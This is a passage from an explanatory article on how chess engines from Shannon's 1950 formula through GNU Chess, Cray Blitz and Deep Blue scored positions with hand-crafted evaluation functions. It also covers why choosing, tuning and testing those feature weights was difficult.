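# Hand-crafted evaluation functions in chess engines and the difficulty of encoding human positional understanding

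## How a chess program scores a position, starting from Shannon's formula of 1950

Most chess engines, the computer programs that play chess, have two main parts. The search tries out sequences of moves, and the evaluation function scores the position at the end of each sequence by how good it is for one side, without looking at any further moves. For about seventy years, people wrote most evaluation functions by hand. A programmer, often with a strong player's advice, chose a list of features, which are patterns the program can detect, such as two pawns of one colour in the same column. The programmer then gave each feature a weight, the number of points it adds or subtracts. Programmers call the result a hand-crafted evaluation. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had one with about 8,000 features. Stockfish, a free engine that has long been among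 the strongest in the world, had one until 2023, when its developers removed it and left evaluation to a small neural network.

Scoring chess positions with a formula goes back to Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) described how a general-purpose computer could play a tolerable game and gave an example formula for scoring a position. *Computer Chess and Search* credits that work with providing a basis for most early chess programs. Writing such a formula means turning what good players know into exact conditions and numbers, and good players do not usually hold their knowledge in that form. They will call a position "a little better for White" and give reasons, but they rarely put numbers on those reasons.

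### Why a program cannot play out the game

Chess involves no chance and both players see the whole board, so, as Shannon pointed out, every position belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. A perfect evaluation function would return +1, −1 or 0 respectively, and a machine with one would need to look only one move ahead. Some games have such a function. In Nim, where players take turns removing matches from piles, a player can write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even count, the player to move loses against correct play. This is the case with piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches (01, 10 and 11 in binary), which have two ones in each column. Nobody has found such a function for chess, and Shannon thought that probably nobody would, because the rules are so arbitrary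 and complicated.

The alternative is to try every line of play until it ends. Shannon took 30 as the typical number of legal moves. One move by White and one by Black then give about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need, on Shannon's figure, more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (The division actually comes to about 10¹⁰⁶ years, so Shannon was being generous to the machine.)

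The figure of 30 legal moves per position is a rough average. Using data from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, Shannon wrote that the number stays fairly constant until the game is nearly over. But *Statistical analysis of chess games* (2023) found that in 3,011 games played by Stockfish, it rises from about 20 to about 40 over the first 20 moves, then falls back to 20 over the next 20. The middle of that range is still 30, which agrees with Shannon's estimate.

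Storing the right move for every position is also impractical, since there are roughly 10⁴³ positions by Shannon's estimate. The method does work for endings with very few of the 32 pieces that start a game. Hsu (2025), in *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950*, notes that complete tables exist for endings with seven pieces and take up roughly 150 terabytes.

### Minimax, and why the score needs a quiet position

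The program has to stop searching before the game ends, so it uses the evaluation function in place of the game's result. It looks a certain number of plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), scores the positions it reaches and works backwards using a procedure called minimax. High scores are good for White, so the program picks the move with the highest score on White's turns and assumes that Black will pick the move with the lowest score on Black's turns.

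Shannon's illustration has three possible moves for White and three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. The lowest score among Black's replies is +1 for the first move, −7 for the second and −6 for the third. White therefore plays the first move and can count on at least +1. One of the other moves might allow a reply that leads to a very good position for White, but Black has no reason to play it. In a deeper search, the program keeps alternating between the highest score on White's moves and the lowest on Black's.

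A full minimax search takes a great deal of computation. Shannon estimated that looking three moves ahead for each side takes about a billion evaluations, which at one microsecond apiece (very optimistic for the time) means more than 16 minutes for each move of the game. Later programs avoid most of this work with alpha-beta pruning, which is not in Shannon's paper. Suppose the program has scored the first of White's possible moves at +1, and the first reply it tries to the second move scores −7. It can drop the second move without scoring the two remaining replies, because Black already has an answer that makes the move worse than +1 and the other replies cannot raise its value. The program still chooses the same move as plain minimax would. If it tries good moves first, the number of positions it must score falls to roughly the square root of the full count, and it can look about twice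 as deep in the same time.

Where the search stops matters as much as how deep it goes. If White's queen takes Black's queen, White is nine points ahead until Black recaptures on the next move. A program that stopped before the recapture would score the position as if White had won a queen. Shannon wanted the formula used only in "relatively quiescent positions" and proposed a crude test for them. Roughly, the program should keep searching while any piece is attacked by a piece of lower value or has more attackers than defenders, with a further condition for checks. It should look at least two moves ahead and no more than about ten.

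Programmers now call this extension quiescence search. It is meant to correct the horizon effect, which Hsu illustrates with a line of play that wins a lot of material just inside the search limit but loses the king just beyond it. To limit the extra computation, Hsu describes adding up the captures on one square, with each side using its least valuable piece first, and starting the sequence only if the total is positive.

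This arrangement divides chess knowledge between search and the evaluation function. Search finds tactics by trying the moves. Tactics are concrete threats that play out within a few moves, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Shannon gave the evaluation function the task of positional judgement, a player's sense of who stands better when no immediate tactic decides the game. It should register "long term" advantages, which last longer than any line the player can calculate, while forks and discovered checks are better left to search, although he conceded that many features are borderline.

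Human masters rely on judgement far more than a machine like Shannon's does. De Groot had masters think aloud as they studied a position. In the case Shannon reproduced, the player considered 44 positions before choosing a move, while Shannon's machine would score a billion.

### The features in words

A chessboard has eight columns, or files, with the letters a to h, and eight rows, or ranks, with the numbers 1 to 8. Pawns move up their file, capture diagonally and never go back, so a defect in the pawns tends to last. That is one reason why so many positional features concern them. The rest of the basic vocabulary is short:

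- An open file is a file with no pawns on it. A semi-open file has no pawns of one's own. Rooks move along files and ranks, so a rook on an open file can reach deep into the enemy position, while a rook behind its own pawn cannot.
- Doubled pawns are two pawns of the same colour on the same file. The one in front blocks the one behind, and neither can defend the other.
- An isolated pawn has no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file. No pawn can defend it as things stand, so pieces have to.
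- A backward pawn has a friendly neighbour, but the neighbour has gone on ahead and the pawn cannot safely catch up. In Hsu's example Black has pawns on c6 and d5 and White has one on d4. If the c6 pawn steps forward to c5, the white pawn can take it.
- Mobility is freedom of movement, which Shannon measured as the number of legal moves. Hsu contrasts a rook in the corner, shut in by its own pawn and knight, with a rook on an empty file and rank. The rook in the corner has no moves and the free one has 14.
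- King safety is how well the king is sheltered from attack, mostly by the pawns in front of it. It counts for less in the endgame, when few pieces remain to attack with.

Long before computers, chess players had maxims such as "rooks belong on open files" and "isolated pawns are weak." Shannon observed that such maxims are assertions about the value of positions. A programmer can therefore, at least in principle, write them as terms in a sum.

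### Shannon's formula

For a position P, Shannon's formula, in a slightly more compact notation than the original, is:

f(P) = 200 ΔK + 9 ΔQ + 5 ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1 ΔM + …

The sign Δ means White's number minus Black's, so ΔQ is the number of white queens minus the number of black ones.

| Symbol | What it counts | Points for each |
|---|---|---|
| K | kings | 200 |
| Q | queens | 9 |
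| R | rooks | 5 |
| B, N | bishops, knights | 3 |
| P | pawns | 1 |
| D, S, I | doubled, backward and isolated pawns | −0.5 |
| M | legal moves available | 0.1 |

The unit is the value of a pawn, though engines today usually report centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Every term is a difference between the two sides, so the formula gives zero when they are equal on every term. The king's value of 200 accounts for checkmate. Any number larger than all the other terms combined would work, because losing the king must outweigh everything else.

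Shannon offered the formula as an illustration, and the dots at the end stand for many terms he left out. It has no term for king safety or open files. An appendix lists these and other candidates, including passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop), rooks on the seventh rank, advanced knights and pins, but gives no weights for them. A rook on an open file does raise the score through M, since it has more legal moves there. At 0.1 pawns per move, Hsu's free rook is worth 1.4 pawns more than the one in the corner. But M counts only the moves that are legal in the current position. The formula also applies only to the middlegame, and Shannon said that the opening and endgame need different principles.

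Later formulas were much longer but kept this basic form. The Stockfish middlegame function that Cafiero (2026) reproduces in *Chess* still consists mostly of White's total minus Black's, feature by feature.

Now take a quiet middlegame position in which both sides have the same pieces and the same number of pawns. White has one isolated pawn and Black has none. Nobody has doubled or backward pawns. White has 36 legal moves and Black has 30. The material terms cancel, which leaves

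f(P) = −0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = −0.5 + 0.6 = +0.1

So White is better by a tenth of a pawn. If the program is playing White and its other options all lead to positions worth 0, it will choose this one and accept the isolated pawn.

That verdict depends entirely on the ratio between two weights, by which five extra moves offset one isolated pawn. Had Shannon set the mobility weight at 0.08 instead of 0.1, the total would be −0.02 and the program would avoid the same position. The formula also gives every isolated pawn the same penalty and every legal move the same bonus. A master would check whether Black can attack the pawn and whether any of White's six extra moves is worth playing.

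Shannon called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 "merely the writer's rough estimate". He wrote that the principles behind them were generalisations from many games and had only statistical validity: "Probably any chess principle can be contradicted by particular counter examples." He considered the right weights open to debate and thought they should be determined by experiment. He sketched one way to do this, in which a higher-level program would change the terms and weights according to the results of the machine's games, but he did not think the methods then available were very practical.

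Shannon also saw why better rules would be hard to write. He noted that chess books are written for people, who can take one or two examples of a typical situation and apply the idea elsewhere, whereas a computer needs an exact description of the situation with all its limits and special cases. He was discussing the stock tactical patterns that masters recognise, but the remark seems to apply at least as well to weak pawns, since it is easy to define an isolated pawn but hard to define when its isolation matters.

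A score of +0.1 is also hard to check. With perfect play the position is a win, a draw or a loss, and in general nobody knows which. Shannon interpreted the scale in practical terms, noting that a player who is a queen ahead has an easy win, while a player who is only a pawn ahead may have a very difficult one. If the score is interpreted this way, the natural test is to see how real games turn out.

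### Slater's test of mobility

The British psychiatrist Eliot Slater tried this in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950). He took games from five tournaments and two matches, beginning with St Petersburg 1914 and including the 1927 match between Capablanca and Alekhine. He defined the value of a type of position as White's wins minus Black's wins, divided by the number of games. A value of +1 means that White always won from there, and −1 that Black always did.

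As expected, a one-pawn lead at move 20 favored the side that had it. It was worth +0.27 when White led and −0.21 when Black did. But one side had won material by then in only 98 of 350 master games. In the other 72 percent, a program that counted only pieces would have had no basis for judging the position during the first 20 moves.

Slater thought mobility could fill the gap. In 78 games that ended decisively by move 40, he averaged the number of legal moves on each side. Both counts rose as the pieces came out and fell as players exchanged them, and the eventual winners had a consistent and growing lead. He then took 380 games in which material was still level at move 20 and compared the results with M, here the difference in mobility on a scale from −1 to +1. The points lay close to a straight line:

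value = 0.086 + 1.658 M

The 0.086 is White's edge when mobility is equal, presumably from having the first move.

These figures allow a rough check on Shannon's guess. If M is the difference in legal moves divided by their sum, which would give it the right limits, then 36 moves against 30 in the example above make M about 0.09. Multiplying by the slope gives an improvement of about 0.15 in the expected result. A pawn was worth about 0.24, averaged over the two colours, so six extra moves are worth around 0.6 of a pawn, which matches Shannon's weight of 0.1 per move. The agreement is probably partly luck, since the result changes with the total number of legal moves, and a player with more mobility usually has other advantages. Still, 0.1 looks like a reasonable guess. The 0.5 for the isolated pawn has no such support, because Slater did not try to measure pawn structure, and said that it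 was far from easy to find any single scale for it.

Slater acknowledged that mobility only weakly predicted the result of a single game. His misclassification rate had a chance level of 89 points per hundred games, which is the result of counting one point for mistaking a win for a draw and two for mistaking a win for a loss. Ranking games by mobility at move 20 cut the rate to 63, and adding material cut it to 55. Slater called this efficiency "rather low", but he doubted that anyone could improve it much without subjective judgement, because players go on to spoil won and drawn positions. From Alekhine's notes to tournament games, he estimated that such errors contributed 40 points per hundred.

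From this he proposed that mobility alone might replace all of Shannon's features for the placing of pieces, including open files. He defined control of space as the number of squares in the opponent's half that a player can deny to the opponent. This correlated with mobility at +0.83, and he thought the two ideas nearly identical. He suggested that a program that handled immediate tactics and otherwise maximised its lead in mobility might play a tolerable strategic game.

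*Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer* includes responses from MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing. Alan Turing's objection was the most damaging. He accepted that mobility was a useful measure of who stood better in normal play, but argued that it did not follow that a player should aim for it. He compared this to studying the laundry of successful men and concluding that the way to get ahead was to send many shirts to the wash each week. Slater replied that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of strategic advantage, so it could not be a mere by-product.

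That reply doesn't really answer the objection. Greater mobility can appear early in a game and still be only a sign of a better position, and Slater's figures came from masters who were not trying to maximise their legal moves. A program that did try would play differently. For example, bringing the queen out early adds more legal moves than developing a knight, but strong players avoid it because the opponent gains time by attacking the queen.

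F. L. Stumpers had discussed Shannon's paper with Max Euwe, a mathematician and former world champion, and both doubted that such a machine would play better than an average club player. Stumpers said that stressing mobility too much would mean going back to the classical school of Siegbert Tarrasch. In the 1920s Réti, Euwe and Alekhine had shown that space and mobility also bring responsibilities, and Alekhine had a defence in which a knight moves about the board without increasing his side's mobility. Slater answered that there are fashions in chess and that this one need not be final. He may have been right, but a weight drawn from games of one period will partly reflect that period's preferences.

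Decades later, *Challenging that Mobility is Fundamental* disputed the fundamental importance of mobility, while granting that every common definition of it correlates highly with having a good position and winning. It also argued that extensive mobility analysis was not worth the effort. Hartmann (1987) extended Slater's kind of test to ten features and 62,965 positions from grandmaster games, comparing the average for winners with the average for losers. He judged the method excellent for finding out whether a feature is relevant, but found that it gave no reliable information about how much each feature should count against the others, which a programmer needs to know to choose between a weight of 0.5 and one of 0.1.

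## Why tuning by hand was slow in the programs of the 1970s and 1980s

Programmers of the 1970s and 1980s had no reliable way to calculate how much each feature should count, so they mostly chose the weights themselves and changed them when the program played badly. Chess 4.5, Cray Blitz and GNU Chess are three examples. David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University wrote Chess 4.5, part of a series that won eight of the first ten North American computer championships. Robert Hyatt, Bert Gower and Harry Nelson wrote Cray Blitz, which ran on Cray supercomputers and won the world computer championship in 1983. John Stanback was the main author of GNU Chess, a free program for much smaller machines. Its scoring rules, including the numbers, fit on about two pages.

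### The pawn rules of GNU Chess

GNU Chess counts a pawn as 100 points, so its points are centipawns. Stanback (1987), in *Heuristic descriptions for CHESS*, lists these penalties for badly placed pawns:

| Defect | Penalty in points |
|---|---|
| Isolated pawn | 12 on the a- and h-files, 14 on b and g, 16 on c and f, 20 on d and e |
| Doubled pawn | 12, but only if it is not also isolated |
| Backward pawn | 6, plus 4 for each enemy attack on it, plus 4 if it is on a half-open file |
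| d- or e-pawn still on its starting square | 10, plus 15 if something blocks it |

Stanback gives no source for any of these numbers. Some of them reflect a recognisable opinion about chess, such as the larger penalty for isolated pawns near the centre, though even that is debatable, since masters often accept an isolated d-pawn in return for active pieces. Their sizes are harder to explain. Shannon had guessed 50 points for each of the first three defects, while GNU Chess subtracts 12 to 20 for an isolated pawn and 6 for a backward one, before the additions.

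They were probably guesses as well. Stanback (1987), in *v01i023*, a newsgroup posting of an earlier version's source code, wrote "I'm a terrible chess player" and admitted spending little time on the positional rules. Stanback thought that better values for the existing rules might help, but that a major improvement would take more chess knowledge. The posted code dates from March 1987. By December, Stanback had raised the rook from 500 points to 520 and the queen from 950 to 980, and had lowered the largest bonus for a knight in the centre from 44 to 30, again without explanation.

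The origin of Cray Blitz's rules is clearer, but most of the numbers are missing. In *Cray Blitz Evaluation*, a book chapter excerpt posted to the newsgroup rec.games.chess, Hyatt (1993) explains that the rules came directly from analysing the program's games. In one game, Cray Blitz won a pawn, then defended another pawn on b2 by putting a rook on a2, where it could not move sideways, and later lost the b2 pawn anyway. The programmers added a penalty for rooks with no horizontal moves. Hyatt conceded that the rule misjudges some positions, but it got rid of some awkward rook moves.

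Hyatt left out Cray Blitz's point scores because they might lead a beginner "completely astray". The scores depended on how the program searched and how fast its computer was. One rule, for example, penalised a king shut in on its back rank, because the search could overlook a back-rank checkmate near its maximum depth. The right size for that penalty depended partly on how often the search missed such mates, so a faster computer or a better search would change it. Programmers therefore could not simply copy another program's weights, or count on their own still being right after a hardware upgrade.

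Sometimes even changing a number was laborious. Slate and Atkin found the evaluation function of Chess 3.6, the last version of their original design, difficult to modify, and wrote that "it was difficult even to find it in the listing of the program" (quoted in Chess Programming Wiki, *Chess (Program)*). In 1973 they rewrote the program and put all its chess decisions into one module, called Evalu8. Within months, Chess 4.0 won that year's championship without much testing or tuning. *Chess 4.5* (Slate and Atkin 1988, first published in 1977) emphasizes practical considerations like these and why the program turned out as it did. Years later, Cray Blitz still had its weights written into the code. The programmers moved them to a separate block only shortly before Hyatt wrote his chapter in 1989, so they could change and test a value without recompiling the program.

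### One weakness, several penalties

The features in an evaluation function usually overlap, even though they are listed separately. Suppose White has pawns on a2, b2, d4, f2, g2 and h2, and Black has pawns on a7, b7, e6, f7, g7 and h7. White's d-pawn is isolated, so GNU Chess subtracts 20 points from White's score.

White loses more than the listed 20 points for the isolated d-pawn. By Stanback's simple definition, a pawn is backward if no pawn defends either it or the square in front of it. Every isolated pawn fits this definition, because only a pawn on a neighbouring file could defend either square. As Stanback words the rules, White therefore loses another 6 points. White loses 4 more because Black has no d-pawn, which makes the file half-open, and 8 more if two black pieces attack the pawn. The total is then 38 points, nearly double the listed penalty. A black rook on d8 also earns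 10 points for standing on a file with no black pawns, and it may well be one of the two attackers.

A total of 38 might be reasonable, because an isolated pawn under attack on a half-open file is weaker than one that can't be attacked. But nobody chose the number 38, and it changes whenever the programmer adjusts one of its parts. Suppose the program keeps neglecting ordinary backward pawns, and the programmer raises the penalty per attack from 4 to 8. The total penalty for the isolated pawn on d4 rises to 46. No single correction restores the old balance. Taking 8 points off the isolated-pawn penalty would bring the total back to 38, but isolated pawns that nobody attacks would then be penalized too little. Stanback evidently noticed the problem in one place, since the doubled-pawn penalty does not apply to isolated pawns.

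Hyatt's Cray Blitz instead treats backward pawns as a special case of isolated pawns and gives them the same penalty, which depends on whether an enemy pawn stands in front. This prevents double counting there, but other terms overlap. An open file next to the king lowers the king-safety score. It also raises the value of the opponent's queen, which depends partly on how exposed the king is. The opponent's rook gets one bonus for being on the open file and another for being close to the king. A programmer who thinks the program overemphasizes king safety has at least four weights to consider.

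Weights can also depend on each other without measuring the same thing. A contributor to the forum thread *Most common/top evaluation features?* advises programmers to add a bonus for having both bishops and a penalty for doubled pawns at the same time, because the two often come up in the same exchange. One side gives up a bishop for a knight, and the other recaptures with a pawn, which doubles its pawns. A program with only the bonus tries to keep both bishops no matter what, while one with only the penalty would presumably give up bishops too readily. Either term could therefore look harmful when tested alone, even if adding both is an improvement.

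### Steps in the score

Many positional rules apply only for part of the game. The king, for example, should stay sheltered in a corner in the middlegame but come to the centre in the endgame, when it becomes a useful piece. The obvious way to program this is with a threshold, as Cray Blitz did. It applied middlegame rules to a king if the opponent's pieces, not counting pawns, were worth more than 13 pawns, and endgame rules otherwise. A queen and a rook are worth 14. If the players exchanged rooks, that fell to 9, and the program switched from favouring a king in the corner to favouring one in the centre. Crossing the threshold also removed the penalties for moving the king before castling and allowed bonuses for isolated passed pawns.

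Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had worked on chess programs and was then writing one for backgammon, described a problem he called the blemish effect in *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains* (1979). Where an evaluation function has a sudden step, a tiny change in the position produces a large change in the score. If the program can influence when the position crosses the step, it will cross sooner when the score is higher beyond it and later when the score is lower, even if that means playing bad moves.

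*Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) gives a chess example. White's king is safe in the corner and Black's is in the centre. One more exchange of pieces will turn the position into an endgame by the program's definition, and the program will then score White's king as badly placed and Black's as well placed. White moves its rook away instead of exchanging rooks, to keep the position a "middlegame". This makes Black's rook stronger, and the endgame comes anyway.

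In GNU Chess, a king in the centre loses about 24 points in the opening and gains about 36 in the endgame, a difference of 60. If a program playing White made this whole change at a threshold, exchanging rooks on an open file could cross it and lower White's evaluation by 60 points, because Black's central king would go from −24 to +36. Retreating the rook would lose only the 14-point bonus for the open file, so the program would retreat.

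The king's value could instead change gradually as pieces leave the board. All the pieces except pawns and kings are worth 6,680 points at the start of a game, and an exchange of rooks removes 1,040. If the 60 points are spread evenly over that range, the exchange moves the king's value by only about 9 points, less than the 14 points for the file, so the program exchanges rooks. Stanback's rules made many terms depend on the total material left, but they don't include the exact curves.

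Berliner called the full remedy SNAC, for smoothness, non-linearity and application coefficients. The evaluation has the form

V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ

where each F measures some feature and each A sets how much that feature counts in the present situation. In Shannon's formula the multipliers were constants, which can only be right on average. Here they depend on the position too, so each term is a product of two changing quantities, and the formula is no longer linear.

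If two quantities each range from 0 to 50, their product ranges from 0 to 2,500 and can swamp all the other terms. Berliner also described a "suicide construction", in which a program told to minimise suffering, defined as the intensity of pain times its duration, can't reduce the intensity but could get the total down to zero by ending the patient's life. To avoid both problems, Berliner wanted each A either to change slowly from move to move or to be calculated once, in the position where the search starts, and kept fixed during the search.

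Berliner found that a game needs about six such multipliers or fewer, even if it has dozens of features. For chess, one was the stage of the game. Another was the size of the lead in proportion to what is left, (W − V)/(W + V), where W and V are the scores of the winning and losing sides. A three-point lead matters much more with fewer pieces on the board, and the formula gives about 0.05 for a lead of 30 to 27 but 0.23 for 8 to 5. A third multiplier was how easy the position is to win, given the number of pawns left and how blocked it is.

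The evidence for the method comes from backgammon. Berliner's program scored 45 percent on a set of textbook problems without SNAC and 66 percent with it. Its share of points against the best commercial backgammon machine rose from 56 to 78 percent. These gains are large, but they don't isolate the effect of smoothness, because the new version also contained new knowledge and eight more months of work. Berliner chose backgammon partly because dice make deep search impractical, which let him study evaluation separately from search. A chess program can sometimes search past a step in the evaluation and discover that delaying was pointless, so the benefit may have been smaller in chess.

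The programmer also still has to choose the numbers for a smooth function. There is now a whole curve to set instead of one threshold, and no chess book says how much a central king is worth when each side has a rook and two knights. Berliner found that the exact shape of the curve did not seem to matter very much, which would make the choice easier if the same is true of chess. Another option was to divide the game into phases with a separate formula for each. Berliner (1977) described trying something similar in *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon*. It improved play, but the boundaries between the classes caused trouble. *Static Evaluation function*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide about a draughts program with several phases, describes fixing this by rescaling each phase's formula so that the score does not jump at the boundary.

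### What a feature costs in search depth

A new feature adds computing time to every position the search scores. With alpha-beta pruning and about 30 legal moves per position, each extra ply multiplies the search time by roughly five and a half. If new features double the time per position, the program searches about 0.4 of a ply less deeply in the same time. A feature can therefore make the program weaker even if it is correct and has a good weight.

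In the 1970s and 1980s many programmers concluded that searching deeper would help more than improving the evaluation. Belle, a machine with special chess hardware built by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon, won a playoff for the 1980 world computer championship against Chaos, which searched only selected moves. *Computer Chess and Search* called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. One playoff is weak evidence, and the two programs differed in much besides knowledge. Still, ten years later Thompson (1990), in *Preface*, described three of the strongest programs, including Cray Blitz, as "intensive applications of technology and known techniques". Cray Blitz searched about 200,000 positions a second in 1990, while GNU Chess searched between 100 and 900 on the machines Stanback used in 1987. At the growth rate given above, that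 difference allows a search at least three plies deeper.

Programmers reduced the time spent on evaluation with techniques such as lazy evaluation, which does the quick parts first and stops if the rest cannot matter. Chess 0.5, a small teaching program that Atkin and Peter Frey published in *Byte* magazine in 1978, used this method. Its evaluation routine had the same name, Evalu8, as the one in Chess 4.5. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess 0.5* (2020), the routine starts from the material balance, which the program updates as it makes moves, and adds the largest possible positional score. If the total is no better than what the side to move can already get elsewhere, the routine returns the material balance and skips mobility, pawn structure, king safety and the rest.

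A program that has already found a move worth +1 pawn may then reach a position in which it is three pawns down. If the positional terms can never add more than 1.5 pawns in total, the position is worth at most −1.5, so the program can reject it without calculating those terms.

Lazy evaluation is only safe if the positional terms have a known and fairly small maximum. GNU Chess gives up to about 300 points for a passed pawn that nothing can stop from becoming a queen. With a term that large, the program must either use a wide margin and skip fewer evaluations, or risk dismissing a winning position as hopeless. A programmer who raises one weight may also have to change the margin. Chess Programming Wiki's *Lazy Evaluation* describes a common form that stops when the score is either far too good or far too bad.

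The time this saves depends on the program. Kaufman, in *Lazy eval*, a much later forum discussion, quotes a programmer who measured a speed gain of roughly 33 percent in the middlegame. That program had one cutoff at 300 to 500 points, before any positional scoring, and a second at about 150, after scoring the pawns. By the earlier estimate, a third more speed adds only about a sixth of a ply. This is useful, but it offsets the time taken by only a few slow features.

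Storing results for reuse saved more time. Pawns move rarely, so the same pawn formation recurs often during a search. Slate and Atkin stored pawn scores in a table, looking up three neighbouring files at a time. Three files are enough to detect an isolated pawn on the middle one, but not to detect features that depend on the whole board, such as a passed pawn far from all the others. Hyatt stored scores for complete pawn formations instead. In a typical middlegame search 10 plies deep, Cray Blitz found 99 percent of its pawn formations in the table, and more than 95 percent of its king-safety scores in a second one. Hyatt could then add almost any rule about pawns without worrying about how long it took to compute.

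The pawn table alone had 2²³ entries of 64 bits, or about 67 megabytes, which was reasonable on a Cray but too large for a home computer of the 1980s. It also helped only with features that depend solely on pawns, such as whether a pawn is isolated. It could not store whether two enemy pieces were attacking a pawn, because the pieces may have moved since the program stored the score. The program had to recompute those terms in every position it evaluated in full, and they often determine whether a weak pawn matters.

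### How many games a change needs

After choosing a new weight, the programmer still had to find out whether it improved the program. The natural test was a match between the old and new versions, but a small change in a weight leaves most moves the same, and the results of individual games vary a great deal.

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead predicts a score of about 76 percent. A lead of d points predicts an expected score of

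E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Near an even score, this curve is almost a straight line. Its slope there is ln(10)/1600 per Elo point, so a change in the score corresponds to about 695 times as many Elo points. If one game's result has a standard deviation of σ, with a win counting as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, the standard error of a match of N games is

standard error in Elo ≈ 695 σ / √N

Without draws, σ is 0.5 between equal opponents. With 36 percent draws it is 0.4, a reasonable value for this purpose. A match of 100 games then has a standard error of about 28 Elo points. A common rule is to believe a gain only if it is at least two standard errors, which here means 56 points. For smaller gains, the number of games rises quickly:

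| Gain in Elo | Expected score | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.1% | about 120 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 770 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 3,100 |
| 5 | 50.7% | about 12,400 |

For a gain of 5 points, the calculation is √N = 2 × 695 × 0.4 / 5 ≈ 111, so N ≈ 12,400 games. Even with that many games, a true gain of exactly 5 points will measure less than two standard errors about half the time. Playing both versions against a third program instead of against each other takes four times as many games in total, because each version's result has its own error.

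In 1987 the default thinking time in Stanback's program was 400 seconds a move. A game of 40 moves on each side, with both versions on one computer, would take almost nine hours. Testing one change to one weight over 12,000 games would take about 12 years. At 10 seconds a move it would still take 111 days, and the result would apply to a program searching less deeply than it did in serious games. Cray Blitz's pawn routine alone has eleven features, and because features overlap, changing one weight is a reason to retest the others.

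Games against people were even scarcer. Early in 1976, according to Frey, in *CHESS 4.5 and CHESS 4.6*, Slate and Atkin rated their program at about 1800 on the American scale, and few informed people would have bet on a program against players above 2000. Two years later Chess 4.6 won a tournament in Minnesota, winning all five of its games. That was good evidence that the program was stronger than its opponents, but five games were too few for its programmers to work out whether the penalty for an isolated pawn should be 12 points or 20.

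Small effects remained hard to measure even after computers became much faster. In the forum thread *Positional gain in LazyEval*, one contributor proposes playing at least 20,000 games to measure how much the inaccuracy of lazy evaluation weakens an engine, and would not be surprised if the loss were still too small to see. By the figures above, 20,000 games are too few to detect a difference below about 4 Elo points. Stockfish's developers eventually got enough games by spreading their tests over volunteers' computers.

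Testing on positions with known answers was quicker, but programmers could fit their weights to the test. Berliner had used textbook backgammon problems to set some of the older program's parameters, so its score of 45 percent was about the best it could do. He later gave up this kind of tuning because many of the problems rarely came up in play and the book's answers were quite often wrong.

This left programmers to rely mainly on the program's losses as a guide, as Hyatt's account shows. In 1984 the international master David Levy easily won every game of a match against Cray Blitz by keeping the position blocked, so that the program could find no tactics. The computer scientist Ivan Bratko suggested a penalty for each "pawn ram", a pair of opposing pawns stuck face to face on the same file, and the programmers added it. They also penalised Cray Blitz for still having all eight pawns, an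 idea Thompson had developed for Belle, to encourage it to exchange at least one. The match had exposed a weakness that the existing features did not cover, but the programmers could not work out from it how many points to deduct for a ram.

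## Deep Blue's evaluation chip and what it added to the machine's strength

Deep Blue's team also learned from losing a match to Garry Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. The score was level after four of the six games, but Kasparov won the last two. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips (and is not the Hsu who wrote about Shannon's paper), compared this with Levy's win against Cray Blitz in 1984. Both players had exploited gaps in each program's chess knowledge, although Hsu thought Deep Blue's gaps were much smaller.

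The team responded by redesigning the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000, and building it into a new chip. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that a number of the new features dealt with specific problems from the 1996 match or from test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. In May 1997, the new Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5. It is hard to say how much the extra knowledge contributed, because the new machine was also about twice as fast.

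### What changes when the evaluation is a circuit

Deep Blue ran on an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, for a total of 480. Each chip could generate moves, evaluate positions and run a short search. In a typical 12-ply search, one processor handled the first four plies, all 30 handled the next four, and the chips handled the last four and the quiescence search beyond them. The processors dealt with less than one percent of the positions, but their software could extend the search to about 40 plies along forcing lines, where a player has few reasonable replies. In searches longer than a minute during the 1997 match, the machine averaged 126 million positions a second.

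The chips did nearly all of Deep Blue's evaluation, and the circuitry for it took up most of their area. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) puts the share at two thirds in the first version. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chip did for a single position.

In GNU Chess or Cray Blitz, each new feature took computing time and so reduced search depth. On a chip, the circuits for different features work in parallel, so the evaluation takes a fixed time however many features there are. Each feature instead takes up chip space and design time. But nobody can add a feature once the chip is made, so Campbell and colleagues had to do without a missing feature or build a substitute from existing ones. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell recalled that this made some problems hard to fix.

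Hsu gave the chips connections for an external circuit that the team could reprogram to recognise new features, but the team ran out of time to use them. It could still adjust all the features' weights from software, even between games of the match. Hsu saw this as a further advantage because he was not a strong player, and he only had to know whether a feature was important and could leave its value for later.

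### Deep Thought 2 and bishops of opposite colours

The team already knew that a missing feature could weaken a machine's play. Its previous machine, Deep Thought 2, played from 1991 to 1995 with a fairly simple hardware evaluation function that could not recognise bishops of opposite colours. A bishop always stays on squares of one colour. If each side has one bishop left and they are on different colours, the weaker side can often block the enemy pawns on squares that the enemy bishop can never attack. Many of these endings are draws even when one side is a pawn or two ahead.

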